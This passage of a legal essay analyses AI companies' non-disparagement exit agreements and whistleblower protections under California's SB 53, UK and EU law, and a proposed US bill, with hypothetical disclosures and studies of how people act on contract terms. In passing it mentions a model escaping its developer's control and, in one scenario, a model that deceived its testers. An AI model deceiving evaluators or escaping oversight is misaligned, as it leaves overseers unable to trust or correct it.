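A personal release avoids these questions. Nanda asked for one after the discussion began, and Anthropic released him from the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. He encouraged others to ask, but warned that he couldn't guarantee the same result. Asking is probably the best course for any past signer who is willing to do it. However, asking alerts the company that the signer may be about to criticise it, which is a good reason for companies to send releases to everyone without waiting for requests.

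### Sofia Liguori and the DeepMind protest

Past signers at Google DeepMind had only an assurance, and the best-known of them, Sofia Liguori, spoke out before she had received it. Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, and explained her reasons in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She told the BBC that she had decided to disregard a contract that in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, according to Radar Digital.

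Liguori had been ready to lose her job over her activism inside the company, but "being sued by Google is different", she said in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). An engineer who loses a lawsuit to Google could lose her savings as well as her salary.

Her departure led British colleagues to check their contracts, and they found similar clauses. International Business Times UK mentions a second researcher who resigned over military work the same month. Dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins.

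In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Liguori had recorded an interview with Ette Media days earlier, published as *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), so she can't have relied on the announcement when she gave that interview or her earlier ones. If Google sued over them, she could argue that it had waived its claim, because it already knew what she had said when it made the announcement. That argument is reasonable, but a letter releasing her by name would give her stronger protection. UK whistleblowing law might also protect some of her statements.

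The news reports differ on what Google's oral assurance means. In Breese's account, Google "will not enforce" the clause. Radar Digital reports that Google "does not apply" it to former employees, and The A.V. Club reports that Google "doesn't plan to enforce" it. A past signer could treat the first as a promise, but the second describes a practice and the third a plan. A signer who wants to rely on the assurance would be safer getting the executive's exact words, preferably in an email addressed to the signer.

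Even the most generous version covers only people who have left. A researcher who posts criticism of Google the day before she resigns couldn't safely assume that it applies to that post.

International Business Times reported that Google has also changed its contracts for new hires, but existing staff wanted the old clause deleted too because they didn't think an executive's assurance settled what they could say. One employee, quoted by The A.V. Club, argued that if the clause isn't enforceable, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people". This is a little unfair to Google, since companies often leave old terms in place out of inertia. But the employee's point becomes stronger once the company has promised not to use the clause. Google would lose very little by deleting it, unless it wants to keep the clause for some exceptional case, in which case the promise isn't complete.

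Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that Google was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively. She gave no timetable or wording, and her newsletter's publisher, The Worker Agency, campaigns for workers, so it is too early to treat the amendment as settled. She puts the London office at 1,200 people, which is a manageable number of contracts to change.

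The office is also about to vote on a union, which could press for one amendment covering all current employees. DeepMind argues that staff may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, so it might refuse to discuss the clause. The amendment would not help Liguori or anyone else who has already left, but Google could cover them with a deed poll.

### A model release, and a checklist for past signers

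A company that wants to free past signers properly could send each of them something like this, signed as a deed if English law applies:

> The Company, for itself and its affiliates and successors, permanently releases Tom from every promise, in any agreement he has signed, not to criticise the Company or anyone connected with it. It also releases him from any promise to keep those restrictions secret. No other person may enforce any of these promises. This release covers statements he has already made. The Company will not cancel his equity, buy it back or restrict its sale because of any criticism. The Company's own promises to Tom continue. His duty to protect confidential information also continues, subject to the exceptions on the attached page.

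The affiliates should sign too, unless the company has authority to sign for them. The attached page would give Tom the same exceptions as Ruth for government reports and public warnings.

A past signer who has received something less complete can check how free she is by asking these questions:

1. Which documents contain the ban? She may have signed it in an employment contract, an exit agreement and a later settlement. A release from one doesn't necessarily end the others.
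2. Did the company write "releases", "will not enforce" or "does not intend to enforce"? Only the first ends her obligation. The last may not even be a promise.
3. Who gave the assurance? A letter from the company that signed her contract is better than a remark by a manager at another part of the group.
4. Does her contract require both signatures for a change? If so, she should ask the company to sign a letter that she can sign as well.
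5. Does English law apply? If it does, she should ask for a deed, or give something in return and have the document record it.
6. Does the company exclude mutual clauses? If hers might be one, she needs a written answer about her own agreement.
7. Is the promise limited to safety concerns, or to statements made after she leaves? Anything outside the limit could still be a breach.
8. May she reveal that she signed, and quote the clause? If not, she should ask for permission, as the 2017 OpenAI employee did.
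9. Could anyone else enforce the clause or block a sale of her equity? The answer may depend on a holding company, an investor or a future buyer.
10. Does she still owe a duty of confidentiality? She almost certainly does, even if the company has released her from the ban on criticism.
11. Can she prove all this without access to the company's systems? She should save the message, with its date and sender, before she publishes anything.

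## Working out whether a given disclosure is protected

Once his old company has released him, Tom can criticise it, but he still has to keep its secrets, and so does Ruth. Many agreements let people in their position reveal a secret only under an exception for "disclosures protected by law", or words to that effect. The phrase costs the company almost nothing, because it permits only what the company couldn't have forbidden anyway. The person who signed has to find out what the law protects, which means answering six questions:

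1. Who am I in law? I might be an employee, a former employee or a contractor.
2. Whom am I telling?
3. What do I believe has happened? It could be a broken law, a lawful danger or a bad decision.
4. How sure must I be?
5. What documents am I using, and how did I get them?
6. Which country's law applies?

One bad answer can be enough to lose the protection.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that, with their affiliates, also have revenue above $500 million a year. Staff can't always tell whether their employer qualifies. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both tests, though more companies probably do now.

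Any employee, including an accountant, can report a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. This older law protects employees in every industry who tell a government or law enforcement agency about something they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. SB 53 gave AI staff much more to report, because it made it illegal for their employers to hide a serious incident from the state or mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

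Only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and theft of a model's weights that causes harm. LawAI points out that a broad reading would include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. Neither reading covers contractors, unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. The text doesn't mention former employees.

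The danger must also be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something like murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
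- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

A risk to exactly 50 people does not qualify. Neither does a huge cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out, which seems a strange omission.

Under SB 53, the covered employee may report to the attorney general, "a federal authority", a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The law requires the attorney general to send the state legislature a yearly summary of these reports, which only makes sense for California's attorney general. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether the law means the state or the federal attorney general, but this worry seems unnecessary, since the federal one is also a federal authority.

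A company may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from giving this information to these people. It also may not "enter into" a contract that prevents her from making a report protected by section 1102.5, but the ban on those contracts omits the word "enforce". The difference could matter to someone like Tom, who signed in 2024. He would also have to convince a court that "employee" includes someone who left almost three years ago.

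SB 53 requires large companies to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, which they can use if they believe in good faith that there is a serious danger. But the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

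Documents are also a problem because Section 1102.5 doesn't stop an employer from acting against someone who discloses trade secrets. SB 53's own protection has no such exception, so a covered employee is better protected than the accountant if the evidence is technical.

### Britain and the European Union

A researcher in London relies on the Employment Rights Act 1996. Her disclosure qualifies if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or harm, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. Even a lawful danger to one person counts, so the British test is much more generous than SB 53's. The Act also covers "workers", who include many contractors and agency staff, and British tribunals have accepted disclosures that people made after leaving their jobs.

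The conditions get stricter as she moves away from her employer:

- If she tells her employer, she needs only the beliefs just described.
- If she tells a "prescribed person", meaning someone on an official list of regulators and other recipients, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that recipient's remit.
- If she tells a reporter or anyone else, she must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. She usually needs to have raised the matter with her employer or a prescribed person first, or to have good reason to expect retaliation if she did. The law drops this last requirement if the failure is "exceptionally serious".

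Section 43J of the same Act makes any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. This applies to exit agreements as well as employment contracts, even if the agreement has no exception at all. But section 43J doesn't help her work out whether her disclosure is protected. The term is void only for protected disclosures and otherwise still binds her, so she has to answer that question first.

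The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, former employees, contractors and suppliers' staff who have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the directive's scope. They can report inside the company or to a public authority. They can go public if they have reported to an authority that did not take appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or manifest danger to the public. No contract can take these rights away. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, add that the recipient of a report must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months.

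The European directive covers a wide range of people and recipients but a narrower range of subjects. A model can be dangerous and still comply with the AI Act, so a disclosure about the danger may not be protected. But the directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, and a worried researcher could argue that her disclosure qualifies on that basis. Each member state has its own version of the directive, so she would need to check the one that applies to her.

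Where someone works usually matters more than where the company is headquartered. A London employee of a Californian company keeps her British rights even if her contract specifies Californian law. But if she writes to California's attorney general, British law treats him like any other outsider, because he isn't on Britain's list of prescribed persons. A colleague in San Francisco who sent the same letter would be writing to a recipient named in SB 53.

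### The proposed American law

The U.S. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is still a proposal. Senator Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 and it went to a committee the same day, the last action BillTrack50 records. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who in August were still urging Congress to pass them. Anyone who wants to rely on the protections should check whether the final defence bill contains them.

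The bill would fill several gaps in California's law. It would cover former employees and contractors, and let them report to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". They could report a substantial and specific danger without showing that it might hurt more than 50 people, and no contract could waive their rights.

The bill has gaps, though. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that it covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so a breach of SB 53 wouldn't count by itself. A report about danger must concern a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. An employer could answer that it had responded, perhaps by holding a meeting, and the employee would have to argue that the meeting wasn't enough. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", which would probably exclude breaking into a colleague's account to get the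 evidence.

Congress could also reduce the protection people have now. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. It's unclear whether such a law would override the whistleblower sections, but a person who signs an exit agreement today can't be sure which rules will apply when she wants to speak.

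### Which mistakes the law forgives

Ganz and Koch explain that a belief is reasonable if a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold it in the same circumstances. A biologist who misreads a biological test would therefore get less sympathy than a programmer who made the same mistake. The standard is still forgiving, and it may sound as though an honest, careful person has little to worry about.

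In SB 53, the "reasonable cause to believe" standard covers mistakes about what the information shows, but not mistakes about who is protected or who may receive the disclosure. A safety tester who has good grounds to think a model could help someone make a weapon keeps her protection even if she turns out to be wrong. She gets no such allowance if she has equally good grounds to think she is a "covered employee" and a court later disagrees, or if she picks a recipient who turns out not to be a "federal authority".

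So the law gives a tester the most leeway on the question she is best able to answer, which is about her tests. It gives her less on what counts as an "authority", though she probably knows very little about how courts read that word.

British and European law are somewhat more lenient about mistakes. A British worker who reports to a regulator on the official list keeps her protection if she reasonably but wrongly thinks the matter is within the regulator's remit. Under the European directive, a worker also keeps her protection if she makes a reasonable mistake about whether the information falls within the directive's scope. Neither rule would help her much if she chose the wrong kind of recipient.

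### Five disclosures

Suppose five people leave another invented AI company in 2027, one large enough for all of SB 53 to apply. They have signed exit agreements that ban criticism and the disclosure of confidential information, with an exception for "disclosures protected by law". All five speak during their last week at work, so the problem of former employees doesn't arise. Four work in California, and Owen works in London.

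| Disclosure | Result | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|
| Ines sends a hidden dangerous test result to California's attorney general | Clear | "assessing" |
| Martin tells a Senate aide that the company broke its own safety framework | Arguable | "authority" |
| Grace criticises the company in public without using confidential facts | Unprotected | "disclosures" |
| Viktor gives an internal evaluation to a reporter | Unprotected | "agency" |
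| Owen describes a lawful military contract to his member of Parliament | Arguable | "endangered" |

**Ines** tests whether models can help people make biological weapons. She finds that a new model gives expert-level help, but the company releases it and leaves her result out of its public report. Her job is to assess this kind of risk, so she is a covered employee on any sensible reading. She also has a second argument, because SB 53 requires a large company to summarise the results of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model. The company may remove details for public safety, but it must describe what kind of thing it removed and why. If it didn't mention the result at all, it probably broke the law, and any employee could report that.

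The result would change if Ines were a contractor doing the same test. It would become arguable if she sent the same email a month after leaving. She can also use the attorney general's hotline, where her identity must be kept confidential during the initial review, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

**Martin** works on the same safety team. The company's published framework promises a test for loss of control before every release, and his manager skipped the test. Martin tells an aide to a US senator about this. A safety framework looks like a voluntary promise, so he first needs to know whether breaking it is illegal.

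A large company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the company doesn't follow that framework. The duty covers only the framework for catastrophic risks, so a promise in a blog post about something else doesn't count. A company can also change its framework and has 30 days to publish a material change, so Martin might be reading an outdated version. Reasonable cause should protect him if he makes that mistake.

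It is harder to tell whether the disclosure to the aide is protected. LawAI thinks "federal authority" is broad but may not include members of Congress, and Luskin also finds it unclear. Martin could argue that Congress is part of the federal government and can investigate companies. SB 53 also requires courts to read it liberally. The company could answer that an authority is a body with enforcement power, and that an aide isn't even a member of Congress. Martin has a better case if the aide works for a committee that has already opened an inquiry, because section 1102.5 separately protects information given to a public body conducting one.

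He could avoid the argument by writing to California's attorney general, who may pass such reports to the state legislature or the federal government. The proposed federal law would give him limited help because it names members and committees of Congress but not their staff, and he would have to show a danger as well as a breach of Californian law.

**Grace** has read in the newspapers that the company releases models every two months, and she posts that this is reckless. She has less legal protection than Ines, who reveals a great deal, because whistleblower laws protect people who pass on information and Grace has only given an opinion on published news. The exception for protected "disclosures" therefore doesn't help her, and the ban on criticism applies. She wouldn't need an exception if the agreement had no such ban, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic now describe their standard terms.

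**Viktor** gives a reporter an internal evaluation showing that the model deceived its testers. A newspaper is not a government or law enforcement "agency", or one of SB 53's permitted recipients. LawAI notes that California doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is extreme and immediate. Ganz and Koch slightly overstate the case when they call such protection unprecedented in the United States, since the Supreme Court sided in 2015 with an air marshal who had warned a reporter about cuts to security on flights. But he worked for the government, and the law he relied on doesn't cover AI companies.

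Specialists also don't fully agree on what the law should be. Ganz and Koch do not recommend adding this protection to American law, because it has no precedent there. In the same month, Gitau and colleagues, a group that includes Ganz and Koch, recommended adding it to the federal bill, with conditions.

In London or Paris, Viktor might have a good case if he had gone to the authorities first and they had done nothing. In California, he could send the evaluation to the attorney general with much less risk. But SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law, so newspaper readers might never learn about the evaluation.

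**Owen** tells his MP that the company sells a model to a foreign army, which uses it to choose targets. The contract is legal, but British law doesn't require illegality if the information tends to show that someone's health or safety is "endangered". Owen probably isn't protected if he only has a political objection to AI companies doing military work, but his case is much better if he can show that the model often mistakes ambulances for military trucks.

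Telling the MP raises another doubt, because members of the House of Commons are prescribed persons only for matters that the official list assigns to another prescribed person. Britain's workplace safety regulator deals with dangers to the public from people's work, but that remit is hard to extend to a foreign battlefield. Owen could instead rely on the stricter test for recipients who aren't prescribed, especially if he had already complained to the company. He would lose protection if telling the MP was itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

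A colleague in California who made the same disclosure about the American military would have less protection, because SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Luskin objects that atomic tests in Nevada were also lawful federal activity, and they killed people. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### The argument over OpenAI's old clause

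Even someone who knows the company well may not be able to tell these people what their contract means. People on LessWrong disagreed about OpenAI's old exit agreement even though they could all read the text and one of them, Jacob Hilton, had been bound by it.

The people who compiled the list of possible signers treated the agreement as a ban on making OpenAI less valuable. Hilton thought they had wildly misread "disparagement", but they were relying on the promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with investors and others. They had found that in contracts "interfere" usually covers anything that disrupts or damages a business. On their reading, even an accurate report of a low safety test score could be a breach, because it might put off an investor.

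Even a narrow reading of that promise wouldn't settle what the ban on disparagement covered. Another commenter asked about someone who was first author of an evaluation that made OpenAI look worse than its competitors, or who wrote a policy paper that was highly critical of its leaders. A tester can publish results that rank a company last without intending to disparage it.

The ban's phrase "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" was ambiguous too. In ordinary English, "calculated" suggests that the author intended harm, but lawyers sometimes use it to mean "likely". An honest evaluator who publishes bad results would be safe under the first meaning, because she intended no harm. Under the second, she would have to argue that a bad score isn't "disparaging", which the company might dispute if the score had lost it a customer.

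Hilton accepted that the agreement's main effect came from how restricted people felt, since enforcing it would have made OpenAI look terrible. He also thought some signers might never have noticed the clause. The commenter who asked about evaluations was more pessimistic, arguing that if the company could cost someone a lot of money whenever it was annoyed, it hardly mattered whether their paper technically breached the agreement.

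### What doubt costs

A rough calculation shows how much a doubtful exception can matter. The expected loss from speaking is:

*chance that the disclosure is outside the exception × chance that the company enforces the agreement if it is × loss if the company wins*

Suppose Ines hasn't spoken to a lawyer. She thinks there is a 30% chance that her email to the attorney general falls outside the exception and, if it does, a 10% chance that the company would enforce the agreement and win. She would then lose her $100,000 severance and pay $300,000 in damages and legal fees. With these invented figures, her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × $400,000, or $12,000.

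Ines's disclosure is protected, so the first number should be close to zero. But a protection she doesn't know about can't reassure her. The company can deter her by leaving her unsure, even if it never threatens her or intends to enforce the clause.

Even if her disclosure is protected, the company might sue, and she might have to spend $50,000 defending herself. If she puts that chance at 2%, it adds 0.7 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $700, to her expected cost. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who successfully sues over a violation, but she would normally have to pay her lawyer long before that.

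The amount of equity at risk changes the answer more than the wording of the exception does. If Ines had $2 million of equity to lose instead of $400,000, the same 30% and 10% would give an expected loss of $60,000. A senior researcher is therefore much more likely than a new one to stay silent under the same exception, and probably knows more.

A lawyer could help Ines a great deal. If she became convinced that the chance of being outside the exception was only 5%, her expected loss from enforcement would fall from $12,000 to $2,000. Martin might pay a lawyer $1,000 and learn that the meaning of "authority" is arguable, which could leave him more worried than before.

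The $12,000 average also makes the risk look milder than it feels, because Ines actually faces, on her estimates, a 3% chance of losing $400,000. Someone with a mortgage may reasonably refuse that risk even if the average loss looks affordable. SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, so her only reason to report is her conscience, and she may doubt that her report will achieve much. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

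The three numbers are hard to estimate, and they affect each other. A company is more likely to sue if it thinks the disclosure is clearly outside the exception, or if the disclosure is very embarrassing. Few people would multiply the three numbers, and the evidence on how people behave when they can't interpret a contract is a separate matter. Still, a protected disclosure looks riskier when the exception is more doubtful.

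Current law deals with this only in part. Gitau and colleagues criticise the federal bill because it would override a confidentiality agreement after someone has spoken, and do little for a person who is still deciding whether to speak. SB 53 does better because it bans the contract itself and requires courts to consider the "chilling effect" on other staff when an employee asks for an urgent order. But it bans only a contract that "prevents" a protected report, and the company could fairly say that its agreement doesn't, because it exempts every disclosure the law protects. The SEC's rule uses the wider word "impede", but the rule covers only reports to the SEC about securities law, and Ines is writing to the attorney general about a biological weapon.

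## How people act on contract terms they cannot interpret

The law protects Ines's email to California's attorney general, but she may never send it if her only guidance is an exception for "disclosures protected by law". Researchers have studied how people respond to contract terms that courts wouldn't enforce, mostly among tenants and ordinary workers. None of them tested an AI company's exit agreement or any kind of carve-out, or asked AI staff what they know about their right to report. Their results are still useful, but need some adjustment to apply to someone like Ines.

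### Tenants with a leaking roof

*The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) reports three online experiments with people in Massachusetts. Participants imagined renting a flat in Boston and signed one of three leases that differed in one term. In one lease, the landlord accepted liability for damage caused by his negligence. In another, he disclaimed it, although state law makes such a disclaimer void. The third lease didn't mention liability. Participants then read that rain had come through the roof two months after they complained about a leak and damaged their television. The repair would cost $200, which the landlord legally owed them under all three leases.

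| | Landlord accepts liability | Lease doesn't mention it | Landlord disclaims liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the repair themselves (397 people) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Would contact the landlord (same people) | 71% | 48% | 42% |
| Believed the landlord had to pay (105 people) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Searched the web before answering (same people) | 66% | 91% | 57% |
| Would pay themselves, without legal information (third experiment) | 3% | 13% | 22% |
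| Would pay themselves, after learning the law (third experiment) | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The void disclaimer did some harm compared with a lease that didn't mention liability, but the difference between 16% and 23% is small enough to be due to chance. A similar gap in the third experiment, which had 405 participants, makes that less likely.

The second experiment offered people a $2 bonus for correctly working out whether the landlord had to pay, and let them look it up. The disclaimer made them less likely to do so. Among those who read the disclaimer and searched the web, only 52% got the answer right. Most searchers spent ten minutes or less, and people who chose to search may have differed from those who didn't, so the 52% figure is weak evidence about what a serious search would achieve.

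In the third experiment, some participants learned that landlords must make repairs and that no lease can remove their liability if they don't. Learning this almost eliminated the disclaimer's effect. Among people who had read the disclaimer, the share who thought they would probably win in court rose from 25% to 74%.

That information was short, free and correct, and people received it just when they needed it. The phrase "disclosures protected by law" gives Ines no such help. Furth-Matzkin also warns that people handle legal information less well in real life than in a survey, and the television repair in these experiments was hypothetical.

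### Workers who learn that a clause is void

A former employee who breaks a promise to her employer risks a lawsuit, which is more serious than the refusal a tenant risks by asking for $200. Research on non-compete clauses is therefore closer to Ines's case. These clauses are promises not to work for a competitor, and some states, including California, generally refuse to enforce them.

Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to think non-competes, including their own, are enforceable even when they clearly aren't. This mistake probably leads some of them to pass up better jobs. It also makes them think their employer is more likely to sue.

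Prescott and Starr then told employees whether their non-compete was enforceable. This changed what they believed and what they expected to do, but an unenforceable clause still seemed to affect whether they would take a new job. The result is less encouraging than the one for tenants. A worker may know that her employer would lose in court and still not want to pay a lawyer to prove it, or she may feel that she should keep her word.

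Doubt about the law may have a similar effect. Furth-Matzkin cites an experiment by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan in which few people were willing to challenge a clause in court after learning that it rested on questionable legal grounds. Martin is in roughly the same position after a lawyer tells him that the meaning of "authority" is arguable.

*Clause and Effect*, by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, measured how people in real jobs responded to non-competes. Two finance firms made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters on short contracts. The researchers randomly varied the pay, whether the contract had a non-compete, how long the non-compete lasted and how noticeable it was. Removing the clause increased movement between the competing firms by 36–52%, or by 30–57% in another version of the abstract. The recruiters faced no actual legal risk from their choices, so the clause reduced movement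 even without court enforcement.

Many recruiters seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job had ended. People who sign exit agreements may also be unaware of the terms until the company contacts them. A company that sends every departing employee a stern letter about "continuing obligations" might silence more people than one with a harsher contract and no letter.

The experiment is also mildly reassuring for companies that worry about leaks. All the contracts included a non-disclosure agreement. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that removing the non-compete led recruiters to reveal secrets, and they could rule out even small effects. Recruiters' secrets are very different from a model's weights, but the result suggests that people released from one restriction can still respect another.

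### When states limited non-disclosure agreements

Beginning in 2019, three American states stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) examines what then happened to employees' reviews of their companies on Glassdoor.

A 2022 draft estimated that the laws lowered companies' average ratings by about 5%, or about 0.2 stars for a company with 3.6. Reviews contained more negative information, and people who wrote something negative became less likely to hide details about themselves.

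Workplace complaints to federal agencies also rose. This may be the most relevant result for Ines, because American employers generally couldn't prevent such complaints even before the change. Some workers had apparently been holding back reports they were already free to make. *Building Human Capital*, a paper on openness about working conditions, cites a similar finding by Cheng and colleagues (2025) that limits on non-disclosure agreements led to substantially more federal safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

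The laws that brought in the new contract terms also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the new terms may not explain all of this. A worker might have spoken up because her contract had changed or because her boss could no longer punish her so easily, and the research doesn't fully separate the two.

### Three reasons for silence

Suppose three of Ines's colleagues also know about the hidden test result, and none of them reports it. Lena thinks her contract forbids it. Omar knows the law protects him, but he is afraid the company will sue anyway and cost him $50,000 in legal fees. Petra doesn't expect a lawsuit. She wants a job at another AI company, and she thinks its managers will hear that she reported her last employer.

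A clearer exception would help Lena most. It would help Omar a little, since a company is less likely to bring a case it will obviously lose. It would do almost nothing for Petra, because the other company can decline to hire her without giving a reason. The expected-loss calculation includes the chance that a disclosure falls outside the exception, which Lena has overestimated, but it doesn't include Petra's worry.

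The studies differ in how well they can tell these people apart.

| Study | Misunderstanding (Lena) | Fear of a lawsuit (Omar) | Career damage (Petra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furth-Matzkin | Measured, by correcting it | Not tested, since tenants were the ones with a claim | Not tested |
| Prescott and Starr | Measured, by correcting it | May explain why the clause still mattered | May also explain it |
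| Cowgill and colleagues | Partly, since many people overlooked the clause | Possible, but only as a mistaken fear | Not separated |
| Sockin and colleagues | Not separated | Not separated | Some evidence, since fewer critics hid who they were |

There is good evidence that people misunderstand contracts and fairly good evidence that correcting them helps. It is much harder to say how many would stay silent even after being corrected. The DeepMind employee who thought an unenforceable clause could only be there to intimidate people might have been describing its effect on someone like Lena or someone like Omar.

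One person can also have all three reasons. If Lena learns that her report is protected, she may start worrying about legal fees, and then about her next job. So if a company rewrote its exception and reports didn't increase, it couldn't conclude that everyone had understood the old one.

### How AI researchers differ from tenants

AI researchers have much more at stake than $200 and can usually afford a lawyer. Someone with $2 million of equity would probably spend more than ten minutes looking up her rights. She could also ask a chatbot, which the tenants in 2019 couldn't. That would help with a question that has a settled answer, such as whether a landlord can disclaim negligence in Massachusetts, but less with whether a senator's aide is a "federal authority", which no lawyer knows either.

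Highly paid people don't always read contracts carefully. Beth Barnes found after signing OpenAI's old agreement that she had assumed its ban on criticism was narrower than its wording. A mistake like hers, the opposite of the tenants', might lead someone to speak more freely than the contract allows.

People who don't read a contract before signing may still read it when a problem comes up. Furth-Matzkin cites a survey in which 51% of Massachusetts tenants who had a rental problem looked at their lease because of it. A researcher about to contact the attorney general would probably check her agreement too, and might pay someone to explain it.

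The fear of career damage is probably stronger in AI. A recruiter can work for thousands of firms, whereas only a few companies do Ines's kind of work, and their managers often know each other. It is also harder for her to stay anonymous than for a Glassdoor reviewer, because if only five people saw the test result, any anonymous report about it must have come from one of them or someone they told.

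A junior employee with no lawyer and little equity may be fairly similar to the tenants, and clearer wording could help her a lot. For a senior researcher who has already taken legal advice, misunderstanding probably matters less and fear matters more. This is a guess, but a survey could test it cheaply by showing AI staff a few sample disclosures and asking which ones their contracts allow.

### How American labour judges treat general exceptions

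American labour judges often have to decide whether an ordinary employee would understand an exception. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions. Companies therefore try to keep a broad restriction lawful by adding a savings clause, a general statement that the restriction doesn't affect legal rights.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, has been sceptical of these clauses for years. In a 2014 case involving the transport company First Transit, it accepted that telling employees about their rights can sometimes clarify an ambiguous rule. But the company's statement covered only union organising, according to ArentFox Schiff's *NLRB Finds 'Freedom of Association' Disclaimer Insufficient to Cure Overbroad Handbook Rules*. The law firm Vorys (2014) explained that the statement was also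 neither prominent nor close to the rules it was supposed to limit.

The Board extended its scrutiny of exit agreements in 2023, in a case about the hospital McLaren Macomb. The hospital had offered employees it was laying off severance agreements that barred them from disparaging it or revealing the agreement's terms. The Board ruled that such broad clauses are unlawful and that a company breaks the law just by offering them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NLRB Rules Against Severance Agreements Deemed Overly Broad in McLaren Macomb Decision* (2023).

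A 2026 case raised nearly the same problem as the phrase "disclosures protected by law". Detrex, a chemical manufacturer, offered a dismissed employee two weeks' pay for signing a release with confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. Each clause had an exception for "activity protected under Section 7". According to Buchalter's *Detrex Corp* (2026), Judge Susannah Merritt quoted an earlier Board decision's remark that employees "do not generally carry lawbooks to work". She found the exceptions inadequate because an average employee wouldn't necessarily know what they meant.

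Ines has the same difficulty, except that she would need several lawbooks. Her exception doesn't even name a statute.

Adding detail to a savings clause doesn't always make the rest of an agreement lawful. Honeywell's 22-page separation agreement had a savings clause that let people communicate with any government agency, report accounting problems to Congress and engage in anything the National Labor Relations Act protects. Brinker recounts in *Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to Respondent's Exceptions* that a judge still found three of the agreement's provisions unlawful, including one that barred departing employees from telling Honeywell's employees what the agreement contained. A long list of officials doesn't help someone work out whether she can talk to a former colleague about her severance pay.

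Judges don't all agree about what employees understand. In *Valley Radiology, P.A* (Giannasi, 2026), the employer offered to forgive the $25,000 a doctor still owed on her signing bonus if she signed a separation agreement. The agreement's confidentiality clause let her disclose its terms only to her lawyer and a few others, or as "otherwise allowed under applicable law". The judge found that clause and a broad ban on disparagement unlawful. The employer had conceded that *McLaren Macomb* decided the matter.

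Five weeks later, in *University of Dayton*, Amchan (2026) dismissed a complaint about an agreement the university had offered to 45 staff, which banned them from disclosing confidential "personnel information". He thought a reasonable employee wouldn't take this as a ban on discussing wages, and he read *McLaren Macomb* as applying only to employers who had also broken labour law in other ways.

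Neither decision relied on evidence of how employees had read the wording. The lease experiments give some reason to doubt Amchan's confidence, because many tenants treated a void term as binding. But the lease disclaimer was clear and the university's clause was vague, so the comparison is imperfect. A better test would be to show the university's clause to a few hundred employees and ask whether they could discuss their pay.

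### Whether McLaren Macomb will last

The Board still applied McLaren Macomb in April 2026, when it ruled against the phone retailer Prime Communications. Two of its three members said they would be open to reconsidering that precedent in a future case (NLRB, 2026). The Senate has since confirmed a third Republican member, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. The new majority has begun reversing precedents, starting with one about workers' outbursts.

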